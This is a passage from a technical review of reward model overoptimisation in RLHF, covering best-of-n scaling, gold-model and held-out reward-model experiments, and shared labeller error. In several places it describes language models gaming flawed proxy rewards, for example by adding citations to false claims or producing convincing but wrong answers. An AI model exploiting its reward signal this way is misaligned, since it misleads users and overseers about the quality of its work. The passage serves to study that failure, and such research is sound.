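A reward model can also be wrong in a systematic way about a small region that its training data hardly touched. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* isolates this mechanism in the treatment example from the previous section, where the benefit rises in a straight line to a peak just short of full strength, then drops to zero. The fitted model is a straight line through the origin. If the peak lies a distance ε below full strength, and the benefit there is 1, the model has

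mean squared error = ε(4 − ε)/12

promised benefit at full strength = 1 − ε/2

None of this predicted gain is real. With the peak at 0.9, as before, the typical prediction error is 0.18. Moving the peak to 0.99 (ε = 0.01) cuts the typical error to 0.06 but raises the predicted gain from 0.95 to 0.995. The false gain therefore grows as the model becomes more accurate on ordinary data.

Testing on split data doesn't expose the false gain, because the example assumes unlimited data and two models trained on separate halves therefore fit the same line and predict the same gain. The paper treats the model as calibrated because its predictions are so accurate overall. A calibration check confined to the highest predictions would reveal the error, but when ε is 0.01 that region contains only 1% of the data.

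Scores can fall further than noise alone predicts even when the model can fit the true relationship, which the straight line could not. In a second construction, people go to location A or B, and their outcomes depend only on a personal trait x, not on the location. The model includes one term for the trait and another for the trait's extra effect at B. Because nearly everyone in the historical data went to B, the two terms are hard to distinguish. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, splits the effect evenly between them.

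The model's predictions are then correct for people at B, but for people at A it predicts only half the trait's true effect. For someone with a negative x, moving to A seems to halve the disadvantage. The model therefore recommends the move and predicts an average gain of about 0.2 times the trait's true effect, although moving changes nothing. A second model trained on fresh data splits the effect in the same way, so it predicts the same false gain.

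A reward model could mistakenly reward a feature that only tends to accompany quality. If accurate answers in the comparisons nearly always cited sources, training might split the credit equally between accuracy and citation. The scores would be right for ordinary answers, but an optimiser could get half the credit for false claims by adding citations to them. Pessimistic selection is meant to address this weakness by lowering the scores of outputs that the data cover poorly.

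The paper also tests the mechanism in a simulation of refugee resettlement across 43 locations. Employment depends on the person and on the location but not on the match between them, so with every location full, no assignment can raise expected employment. The standard method still produced estimated gains of around 60%, similar to the 22–75% in published studies of real data. This discredits the evaluation method more than the policies, because one of the original teams has since found support for a gain using estimates that do not rely on a predictive model.

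### Correct and incorrect answers compete for the top score

On problems with checkable answers, quality has only two values, and best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse this as a race between two upper tails. If the scores in each group are normal, the highest of m scores is roughly

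mean + standard deviation × √(2 log m)

At small n, the group with the higher mean tends to win. As n grows, so does the square root, and the group with the wider spread eventually wins regardless of the means. This gives four phases.

| Scores of correct answers, relative to incorrect ones | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|
| Higher mean, wider spread | Rises towards 100% |
| Lower mean, wider spread | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
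| Higher mean, narrower spread | Rises, then falls towards zero |
| Lower mean, narrower spread | Falls towards zero |

A reward model that is right more often than not when comparing one correct answer with one incorrect answer can still fail at large n, even with light-tailed errors, because its errors vary more among incorrect answers. This is a form of dependence between error and quality. Heavy-tailed scores do no harm if correct answers dominate the tail. Even when correct answers dominate the tail, results improve slowly with n if the reward model is imperfect. The chance of failure shrinks only as a power of n with normally distributed scores, whereas it shrinks exponentially with a perfect reward model.

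In the phase where accuracy rises and then falls, the best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at about

n* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

Yano and colleagues turn this into a rule for stopping early. As scores come in, the rule fits a mixture of two normal distributions to them and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers. After a minimum of 32 samples, it stops sampling if the other distribution is wider and the estimated n* is no larger than the number of samples drawn so far.

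The estimate of n* is very sensitive to the gap between the mean scores of correct and incorrect answers. When a reward model called RAMO scored grade-school maths answers, correct answers had a mean of −2.8 and a variance of 0.49, while incorrect answers had a mean of −4.0 and a variance of 1.4. These figures give an n* of about 22, but changing the gap between the means by 0.1 moves it to 13 or 37. When the variances are nearly equal, n* is too large to matter.

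The experiments used 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, along with six reward models. The problems covered maths, formal proofs and programming. Correct answers had the higher mean score in all 18 combinations of reward model and dataset for which the paper reports averages, and incorrect answers had the larger variance in 16 of them. About 71% of individual cases met the condition for an eventual decline.

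Overall accuracy still rose up to n = 8,192 for all four reward models with full results in the appendix. With the smallest, a 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model, it rose from 32.6% at n = 32 to 37.3% at n = 8,192. Some of the declines may occur only at values of n larger than those in the experiment. The score distributions in many of the combinations are also skewed to the left, so part of the extra variance among incorrect answers comes from answers with very low scores, which cannot be selected. Variance is then a poor measure of the upper tail, and the condition will flag too many cases.

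On the problems that the team classed as reward hacking, accuracy with the same Skywork model fell from 15.8% at n = 32 to 3.7% at n = 8,192. Early stopping raised the final figure to 7.9%, half the accuracy at n = 32. These figures should be read with some caution, because the samples came from a fixed pool of 10,000 answers. At n = 8,192, most samples for a problem include the highest-scoring answer in the pool, so that same answer is selected each time.

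Across all problems, the rule saved 28% of the samples and left final accuracy with this model almost unchanged. The best result was with a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI: accuracy rose from 34.3% to 35.0%, and the rule saved 32% of the samples. So far the rule is more useful for saving computation than for improving answers. It can also do harm by stopping before a late recovery when correct answers have a lower mean score but a wider spread than incorrect ones. This combination occurred in 1.4% of cases, or 0.4% when counting only those where the means differed by at least one point.

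### Telling the mechanisms apart

The most informative data are re-rated gains at several strengths of optimisation, such as different values of n. Under the simple model of error, the re-rated gain rises with the proxy gain and may level off, but it cannot fall, even if quality is not normally distributed. Differentiating Tweedie's formula shows that the slope of expected quality against the score is the variance of quality among outputs with that score divided by the error variance, and this ratio cannot be negative.

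If the proxy gain rises while the gain measured by re-rating the outputs falls by more than sampling error, the likely causes are heavy-tailed errors, errors that depend on quality, or a region that the training data covered poorly. Error that is independent of quality cannot make average quality fall below that of unselected outputs, however heavy its tail, because a better output is still at least as likely as a worse one to reach a high score.

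A weak correlation between proxy scores and new ratings among the winners is much poorer evidence. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* describes a benign case in which this correlation falls to zero as selection becomes stricter, even though quality keeps rising. Selection leaves the winners with similar scores, so the small differences between those scores explain little of the variation in the new ratings.

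Averages over many prompts can also hide a decline. In Yano and colleagues' experiments, overall accuracy rose while accuracy on some problems collapsed. Grouping prompts by whether their own ratings fell would exaggerate the collapse, because some ratings would have fallen by chance. An analyst can avoid this by choosing the groups in advance, for example by type of task, or by using one set of ratings to identify the groups and another to measure the decline.

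## Experiments that use a large reward model in place of people

Finding where true quality starts to fall requires rating outputs at many strengths of optimisation, which is too expensive to do with people. If people prefer the optimised outputs about 65% of the time, measuring that figure with a standard error of half a percentage point takes roughly 9,100 comparisons. Plotting quality against optimisation strength requires many such measurements, and studying how the curve changes with the size of the reward model requires many curves. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of people, and many later experiments have copied their design.

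### A gold model as the labeller

The experimenter treats the scores of a large reward model, the gold model, as the truth. A language model generates pairs of outputs, and the output with the higher gold score in each pair is labelled the winner. The experimenter trains smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimises the language model against a proxy, and scores the results with both the proxy and the gold model. Measuring how far the gold score falls short of the proxy score at another strength of optimisation then requires only some computing time.

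Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had built for its InstructGPT language models. Their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they kept a tenth of these for validation. They shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting language model's outputs averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of one.

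The gold model is much larger than most of the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) justifies this gap by arguing that it imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for any finite network to capture. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses the same argument for its own 7-billion-parameter gold model.

Gao and colleagues evaluated best-of-n by drawing one large pool of outputs per prompt and reusing it for every n up to the size of the pool, because drawing fresh samples for each n would be slow when n is large. For each output, they calculated the probability that it would have the highest proxy score in a random subset of size n. The average of the gold scores, weighted by these probabilities, is the expected gold score of best-of-n.

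One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, with scores of 0.95 and 0.55. The tornado answer clearly won because the proxy overrated it. But the gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, which few people would do.

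### The rise and fall of the gold score

Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold gain with one formula for each method:

best-of-n: gold gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are positive constants whose values depend on the method and the proxy. The square root is a natural choice for best-of-n because, with normally distributed scores, the expected highest of n draws is close to 1.3 × d standard deviations for any n from 4 to 1,000. A perfect reward model would therefore give almost a straight line when score is plotted against d.

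The team found the formulas by trying several, not by deriving them from a theory. However, they settled on the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it predicted the results well when they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). That successful prediction is much better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen.

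The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold gain is α²/(4β). (A figure caption in the paper mislabels α/(2β) as the maximum gold score.) Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25. The peak is then at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to best-of-147, and the gold gain there is 1. Suppose also that the proxy gain is 1.25d.

| n | KL (nats) | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Shortfall from the difference in slope | Shortfall from the bend |
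|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.69 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.04 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 1.48 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.95 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 2.50 |

These coefficients are only illustrative, but any curve of this form is nearly flat around its peak. Best-of-16 achieves 90% of the highest possible gold gain, and going from 147 outputs, the peak, to 1,000 loses only 5% of it. A developer who moderately overshoots the peak therefore lowers the quality of the outputs only slightly, even though the proxy score becomes a much worse estimate of that quality.

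### Regression to the mean in the fitted curve

The last two columns of the table follow Gao and colleagues' interpretation of α and β. If the proxy's only fault were independent normal error, the gold gain would be a fixed share of the proxy gain, equal to the reliability. Two straight lines with different slopes would have this relation, so Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between the slope of the proxy score and α as regression to the mean. In the example, the slopes of 1.25 and 1 imply a reliability of 0.8.

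The β term makes the gold curve turn downwards, which such error cannot do, so the team attributes the term mostly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. In their experiments, β shrank as the proxy got larger, which they interpret as greater robustness.

The division is rough, because the proxy scores were not quite linear in d and Gao and colleagues found no formula that fitted them satisfactorily. It also depends on the proxy's scale. Multiplying every proxy score in the example by 0.8 would remove the difference in slope without changing which outputs best-of-n selects. Some of the slope difference may not be chance error. As they acknowledge, if long answers tend to be good only because informative writers write at length, a proxy that rewards length will add to the difference in the same steady way.

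Their interpretation leads to a prediction about repeated rounds of feedback. A developer can stop partway, collect new comparisons on the language model's current outputs, train a new proxy and continue. Suppose that k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, that the distances add up, and that α and β stay the same. Adding up the reinforcement-learning formula over the rounds gives

gold gain = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

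Repetition therefore adds β × d × log k and does not change the α term. This makes sense if α reflects regression. Each new proxy is trained on the kind of output that the language model now produces, but it also has new chance errors, and each round selects on those errors.

The prediction cannot be right for very short rounds, because the formula has an infinite slope at zero. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, one round reaches its peak gold gain of 1.36 at d = 2.72. Splitting the same distance into two rounds would give a gain of 2.30, and four would give 3.24. The last figure exceeds α × d because each of the four rounds is shorter than d = 1, where the logarithm is negative and the penalty term adds to the gain. Gao and colleagues say the result can hold only up to some number of rounds, and they did not test it.

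### Larger models, reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with better outputs and gained less from optimisation, but it did not exploit the proxy more. Its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence as the smaller model's, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

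Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gain and to pass the peak, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. They looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the two scores at first but then reached a higher peak gold score.

In these runs, the gold score depended only on how far the language model had moved from its starting point, with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The team warns that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

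### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they could not find as clean a rule for the amount of data as for the size of the proxy. Aouad and colleagues propose one, published in September 2026. In their model, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ, and no method of optimisation can beat the limit

real gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

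where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible outputs that suit a given prompt.

The K in the formula limits the gain from selection even when quality is known perfectly. For best-of-16 the limit is 1.92σ, and a perfect reward model would gain 1.77σ. The logarithm comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other output, so the expected quality of the others is average. A developer can therefore do no better than pick the best of these roughly 2pM outputs, and the expected maximum of n normal draws grows only as the square root of log n. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable dataset and proxy can come within a constant factor of the limit, even with noisy labels.

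To test the rule, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model based on Llama and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters based on Qwen3. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and evaluated it on 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold gain that best-of-n reached at any n.

With the smallest proxy, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variance in the peak gains of ten trained models (R² = 0.992). In another test, the gold model's labels were drawn at random using Bradley–Terry probabilities, so 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels, and the R² was 0.951. Replacing best-of-n with a reweighting of the responses that imitates ideal reinforcement learning made little difference.

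The rule implies steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) from 2.53 to 3.55. If the fitted curve still held beyond that, another improvement of the same size would require about 1.2 billion comparisons.

The evidence is strong that the gain grows very slowly with M, but weaker that it follows the exact √(log M) formula. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well without label noise (0.990) and slightly better with it (0.954). For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fitted better than log M in the test without label noise. The team increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The curve may therefore partly reflect the benefit of more varied prompts.

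The results show the best achievable gain rather than the gain a developer would get, because Aouad and colleagues chose the best n using the gold scores, which a developer with only a proxy cannot do. Their theory also assumes that the proxy score is the correct expected quality given the data, which means that harder optimisation never lowers the expected gold score. They still recommend letting the permitted KL divergence grow with log M, because they say a faster increase risks overoptimisation.

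### Why accuracy is a poor guide to the outcome

Developers usually compare reward models by accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the model gives the winner the higher score. If independent normal error were the only problem, accuracy would be all they needed. For two random outputs to the same prompt, the difference in proxy scores and the difference in quality would have a correlation equal to the square root of the reliability. The chance that two such normal variables have the same sign is a standard result, and solving it for reliability gives

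reliability = cos²(π × accuracy)

An accuracy of 75% would mean that half the proxy gain is real, 65% would mean about a fifth, and 85% about four-fifths.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) calculated this relation numerically and compared it with experiment. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each one then served as the gold model for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs of gold and proxy models. For every pair, they divided the gain in gold reward from optimising against the proxy by the gain from optimising directly against the gold model.

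More accurate proxies generally led to better results. The rank correlation between accuracy and outcome was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. But proxies of similar accuracy produced quite different outcomes, and some pairs lay far from the theoretical curve. Under best-of-n, gold scores hardly fell when the gold model had been trained on unflipped labels, but they fell noticeably with almost every proxy when 15% of its training labels had been flipped. Wen and colleagues suggest that errors other than independent noise affected the results in the latter case.

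Accuracy weights all mistakes equally, but optimisation mainly exposes mistakes about high-scoring outputs. The team's results fit this explanation. Accuracy predicted the outcome of reinforcement learning better when the winners in the test pairs came from the top of the gold ranking. For best-of-n, which shifts the outputs less, winners from the middle of the ranking worked better. Testing with five responses per prompt instead of two improved the correlations slightly.

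A standard measure of calibration error barely predicted the outcome, with rank correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for reinforcement learning. The weak correlation is unsurprising for best-of-n, because stretching a proxy's scores changes its calibration but not which output scores highest.

All ten reward models shared an architecture and differed only in random label noise, so the study includes few of the systematic differences between reward models from different developers. Accuracy might predict the outcome even less well among models from different developers.

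### Judges that write their verdicts

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports an October 2026 experiment in which the more accurate reward model often produced the worse language model. The reward models read two outputs and wrote which was better, instead of calculating a score for each. Some wrote only the verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first.

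The task was creative writing. The gold model, with 32 billion parameters, was trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story in each pair had received more votes, and it was right on 79% of 1,000 other pairs. It then labelled about 21,800 story pairs to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Finally, language models were trained with an online form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that uses comparisons without a separate numerical reward. The language models wrote two new stories for each prompt, a judge picked one, and training made the chosen story more probable relative to the other.

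Raychev and colleagues compared successive versions of each language model and summarised the results as Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a comparison. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, that judge's rating of the language model rose from 1808 at step 320 to 1972 at step 460, while the gold model's rating fell from 803 to 502.

The judge's ratings and the gold ratings have separate zero points, so one cannot be subtracted from the other, but each set implies a win rate for the later version against the earlier one. That rate is 72% under the judge's ratings and only 15% under the gold ratings.

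Part of that fall may itself be regression to the mean, because step 320 had the highest gold rating of the run. The ratings also fluctuated, with the same model's gold rating dropping from 577 at step 450 to 501 at step 460. The decline from 803 is still much larger than these fluctuations.

At every size, the reasoning judges were more accurate than the verdict-only judges on held-out story pairs. But the verdict-only judges produced the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons, and their average lead across all eight was 126 points. The 95% interval for the gap excluded zero in five of the eight, though these intervals leave out variation between repeated training runs. Similarly, one reasoning judge produced a better language model at 79.2% accuracy than it did later in its training, at 82.3%.

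Raychev and colleagues point out that two judges with the same error rate can push a language model in different directions if they err on different pairs. The accuracy test used human-written stories, but what matters in training is how the judges compare the language model's new stories. The experiment does not show that reasoning causes the problem, because the two types of judge also differed in training method.

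The gold model may also have favoured the verdict-only side, since it was itself a verdict-only model, from the same Qwen3 family as the judges. When a different, larger Qwen3 model compared stories from the best versions in two of the eight settings, the verdict-only side won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is consistent with no difference between the sides. The gold model could also give high ratings to output with obvious faults. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best verdict-only version began with the same line.

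### Training directly on comparisons

Ordinary DPO works from a fixed set of comparisons and has no separate proxy to exploit, but it also overoptimises. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. People made the comparisons used for training. GPT-4 replaced the gold model only at the end, to compare the new summaries with those in the dataset.

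As the models moved further from their starting point, their win rates rose and then fell. With weak KL penalties, most runs peaked after training on a quarter of the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

The reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But the best-of-n formula, which is quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, has a form that fitted about as well. The experiment therefore supports a curve that rises and then falls with d, but does not favour either formula.

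DPO, SLiC and IPO each have an implicit reward model, which scores an output by how much its log probability changed during training. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between the accuracy of this score and the win rate for DPO and SLiC. They found a weak relation for IPO, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

They trace overoptimisation to the tiny share of possible outputs that the comparisons cover. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one comparison in which A beat B and one in which B beat A. DPO's loss is at its minimum as long as A and B remain equally probable relative to the starting model. Giving each of them half the probability would minimise the loss, but so would moving nearly all the probability to C, which appears in no comparison.

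### What a gold model leaves out

In a gold-model experiment, the gold score is correct by definition. Real feedback adds a further gap between the labels and what people want, for example when a labeller picks an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues call the absence of this gap the main limitation of their work. A language model that learned to produce convincing but wrong answers could therefore show no shortfall in such an experiment if the gold model also scored those answers highly.

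Proxies may also learn to match a gold model's judgements more easily than people's, because a neural network can compute every quirk of a gold model. In three of the experiments, the gold model and the proxies even came from the same family (GPT-3 for Gao and colleagues, Llama 3 for Wen and colleagues, and Qwen3 for Raychev and colleagues), while Aouad and colleagues used different families. This easier match would make the simulated shortfall smaller than the real one. Very small proxies make it larger, since a reward model with 3 million parameters makes errors that a developer's full-sized one would not. The shape of the curves is therefore more likely to carry over to human feedback than the size of the shortfall.

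A proxy trained on human labels fits some of the labellers' mistakes, which is one source of regression. Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on noiseless labels, so the proxies' chance errors came only from limited data, limited model size and the randomness of training. The team had tried random labels but found the results noisier.

The noisy-label test by Aouad and colleagues partly fills this gap, since the growth with M stayed slow under label noise. But they flipped each label independently, so the errors tended to cancel out as the dataset grew. People also share some mistakes, such as favouring a confident tone, and collecting more data from the same people would reproduce that preference rather than average it out.

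## Experiments with held-out reward models trained on separate data

A developer with real human comparisons can look for overoptimisation without building a gold model. The developer randomly splits the comparisons in half and trains a reward model on each half, using one as the proxy and the other as the held-out model. Mistakes that the proxy learns from chance features of its half should not systematically recur in the held-out model.

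This design needs no new labels, and the developer can re-rate the language model at as many stages of training as computing time allows. But each reward model learns from only half the comparisons, so the proxy in the test is noisier than one trained on all of them. This makes the measured shortfall somewhat larger than it would be in normal use.

### Seven sizes of reward model

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment of this kind. Crowdworkers talked to Anthropic's language models and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful one. Researchers at Anthropic split about 140,000 of these comparisons in half and trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters,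 on each half.

In one set of runs, the team trained language models of all seven sizes against the 52-billion-parameter proxy. In another, they trained each language model against a proxy of the same size. Throughout training, they scored every language model with held-out reward models of all seven sizes. The KL penalty was so small that it rarely took more than 0.1 off the score.

In every run, the proxy and held-out scores agreed closely at first, and then the held-out score fell behind. With the largest reward models, this began after about 150,000 training samples. If the proxy's errors were pure chance, the held-out score would fall short from the start, in proportion to the gain, though a small shortfall would be hard to see on a graph. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs did have a gap between proxy and gold scores early on. The two Anthropic reward models may have agreed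 for so long because they shared errors, but the difference could also be due to Gao's proxies being much smaller.

For much of training, the reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence. Bai and colleagues explain this by treating training as a small change to the starting model. A change of size δ alters the average reward in proportion to δ, but the KL divergence only in proportion to δ², so the reward grows with the square root of the divergence.

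They also concluded that larger reward models are more robust. The better evidence is that language models trained against small proxies eventually scored badly on the 52-billion-parameter held-out model, whereas models of the same sizes trained against the largest proxy did better. The same language models also showed bigger gains when scored by larger held-out models, but this is harder to interpret. A less accurate reward model that is well calibrated gives scores that are closer together, so a small held-out model would show a smaller gain even if the proxy had no faults. The team subtracted each reward model's average score on a common set of samples, which aligns the zero points but not the scales.

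### Calibration and the crowdworkers' ratings

Bai and colleagues also checked the scores on ordinary comparisons. They grouped pairs of responses by the difference in their scores and counted how often people had chosen the higher-scoring one. Reward models trained only on the helpfulness data matched the Bradley–Terry prediction very well. Those trained on both kinds of data were slightly underconfident, meaning that people chose the higher-scoring response a little more often than predicted. The team therefore expected reward scores within the tested range to predict people's preferences reliably.

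The team's final reward model was less accurate on better responses. It agreed with people on 74% of test comparisons between responses from the initial language model, 70% when the responses came from best-of-n (usually with n = 16), and 67% when they came from models trained by reinforcement learning. This drop does not prove that calibration had failed, because good responses have similar scores and even a perfectly calibrated model is less often right about close pairs. But the training data also contained few very good responses, so the model had less to learn from for the kind of responses that optimisation favours.

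To check whether the gains were real, the team asked crowdworkers to chat with two versions of the language model at once and pick the better response at each turn. They converted these choices into Elo ratings, where one point of reward score corresponds to about 174 Elo points. The ratings rose considerably during training, but by much less than the reward scores predicted.

According to an appendix, a significant part of this gap comes from a shift in the kind of conversation being scored. The original prediction used the reward model's average score on prompts held out to monitor training. On those prompts, the language model wrote only the final response of a conversation that other models had written. In the crowdworkers' tests, the models under comparison wrote every response. When the team instead used the same reward model's average score on the crowdworkers' conversations, the predicted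 ratings fell substantially.

Next, Bai and colleagues calculated Elo ratings from which response the reward model scored higher in each of those conversations. This made little difference, so converting scores into ratings was not the main problem. The remaining problem was that the reward model and the crowdworkers disagreed about the same responses. They show the breakdown in a graph but do not give percentages for each part.

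A large part of the gap between the training curve and the human ratings comes from scoring different conversations, so only the remaining disagreement is a shortfall in the strict sense. A developer who compared the two directly would attribute too much of the gap to the reward model.

Another possible cause the team names is that preferences may not add up along a single scale. Suppose version A scores 2 points above B, and B scores 2 points above C. The scores imply that A should beat B 88% of the time, B should beat C 88% of the time, and A should beat C 98% of the time. If people actually prefer A to C 95% of the time, the true difference between A and C is only 2.9 points rather than 4, even though both 2-point differences were correct.

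The optimisation still improved the assistant. Crowdworkers preferred the final model's responses to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, though the team warns against generalising this result to real-world tasks. In a separate test of best-of-n, the crowdworkers' ratings rose with each increase in n, from 1 to 4, 16 and 64.

Bai and colleagues attributed the loss of accuracy at high scores to a lack of data there, and began collecting comparisons on their newest models roughly every week. They tested this with two training sets of about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. One contained only responses from the initial language model, while the other was an even mixture of responses from the initial model, best-of-n sampling and models trained with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the language model that resulted from the mixture. The sets were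 the same size, so the better coverage of good responses must have helped.

### Why a held-out model understates the problem

Bai and colleagues call their split-data experiments inconclusive because the held-out reward model may fail in the same way as the proxy. The more of the proxy's error the held-out model shares, the bigger this problem is.

Suppose the proxy's scores have a variance of 1, made up of three independent, normally distributed parts: 0.5 from quality, 0.2 from error that both reward models share, and 0.3 from error specific to the proxy. By the same argument as for the reliability formula, each part contributes to a selected output's high score in proportion to its variance. If an output scores 1 point above average, then on average 0.5 points of that come from quality, 0.2 from shared error, and 0.3 from the proxy's own error.

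The held-out model's separate errors average zero, but its rating includes both the quality and the shared error, so it rises by 0.7 for each unit of proxy gain. For best-of-16, the proxy gain is 1.77, the held-out gain is 1.24 and the real gain is 0.88. The developer would measure a shortfall of 0.53 when the true one is 0.88.

Estimating reliability from the correlation between the two reward models fails in the same way. If they are equally noisy, their scores have a correlation of 0.7, and the developer would conclude that 70% of the gain is real when only 50% is.

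More data can make the test look better because it reduces the proxy's own error but not the error that labellers share. In the following figures, the variance of quality stays at 0.5 and the variance of the shared error stays at 0.2.

| Variance of the proxy's own error | Held-out gain as a share of the proxy gain | Real gain as a share of the proxy gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 63% |
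| 0 | 100% | 71% |

In the last case the two reward models agree perfectly, yet 29% of the reported gain is unreal.

The Anthropic data contain likely examples of shared error. Crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken web links, and such choices would appear in both halves of a random split. In the harmlessness comparisons, crowdworkers picked the more harmful response, so the data contained little information about how to answer a sensitive question well rather than just avoid harm. Some early language models learned to recommend therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure, and a held-out model trained on similar comparisons would probably have scored those replies highly too.

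### How much error reward models share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point to another source of shared error in the Anthropic experiment. Both reward models started from language models with the same pretraining data, the large body of general text that a model first learns language from. The Google team measured how much pretraining matters while studying whether combining reward models prevents overoptimisation.

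The researchers pretrained five models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five differed only in their random seed, which determined their initial parameters and which part of a shared body of text they learned from. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times on the same human comparisons, using different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task. Reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, the 25 largest averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

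The team used each reward model to choose the best of n summaries, then scored those summaries with the other reward models. These are the average gains over a single random summary for the largest models.

| n | Proxy gain | Gain by raters with the same pretraining | Gain by raters with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.57 (90%) | 0.49 (76%) |
| 8 | 1.48 | 1.33 (89%) | 1.13 (76%) |
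| 64 | 2.21 | 1.96 (89%) | 1.68 (76%) |

The share of the gain that survives is nearly the same at every n, as the simple model of chance error predicts. In the terms of the worked example, about 11% of the variance in a reward model's scores comes from its fine-tuning seed and another 13% from its pretraining seed. The other 76% is a mixture of real quality and errors common to all the models, which learned from the same labels. Comparing the models' scores cannot separate real quality from these shared errors.

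The pattern holds across the three sizes, for both summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness data. At the largest n tested, the gain measured by raters with the same pretraining was 89–94% of the proxy gain, compared with 74–81% for raters with different pretraining. Changing the pretraining seed therefore made a substantial difference, even though the architecture, text source and comparisons stayed the same. Reward models from different developers may share less error than models that differ only in pretraining seed, while two models trained from one base model, as in a typical split-data test, probably share more.

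Reward models can often rank different outputs first without losing much of the gain. When choosing among n = 64 summaries, two of the largest models picked the same one only 26% of the time if their pretraining differed, compared with 43% if it was the same and under 2% by chance. The summary one model ranks first is usually near the top for the other.

As reinforcement learning went on, the reward models' rankings of a language model's new summaries agreed even less, particularly when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models had different pretraining. The share of error that a held-out model misses on ordinary outputs therefore does not reliably predict the share it will miss later in training.

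A reward model can detect a severe failure even when it was trained on the same comparisons as the proxy. Eisenstein and colleagues re-scored their language models with T5-XXL, a larger reward model trained on those shared comparisons. On the helpfulness task, with single 220-million-parameter proxies, cutting the KL penalty to a quarter of its value lowered the T5-XXL score from 1.43 to −0.35. With 3-billion-parameter proxies, the same cut raised the score from 1.59 to 2.32.

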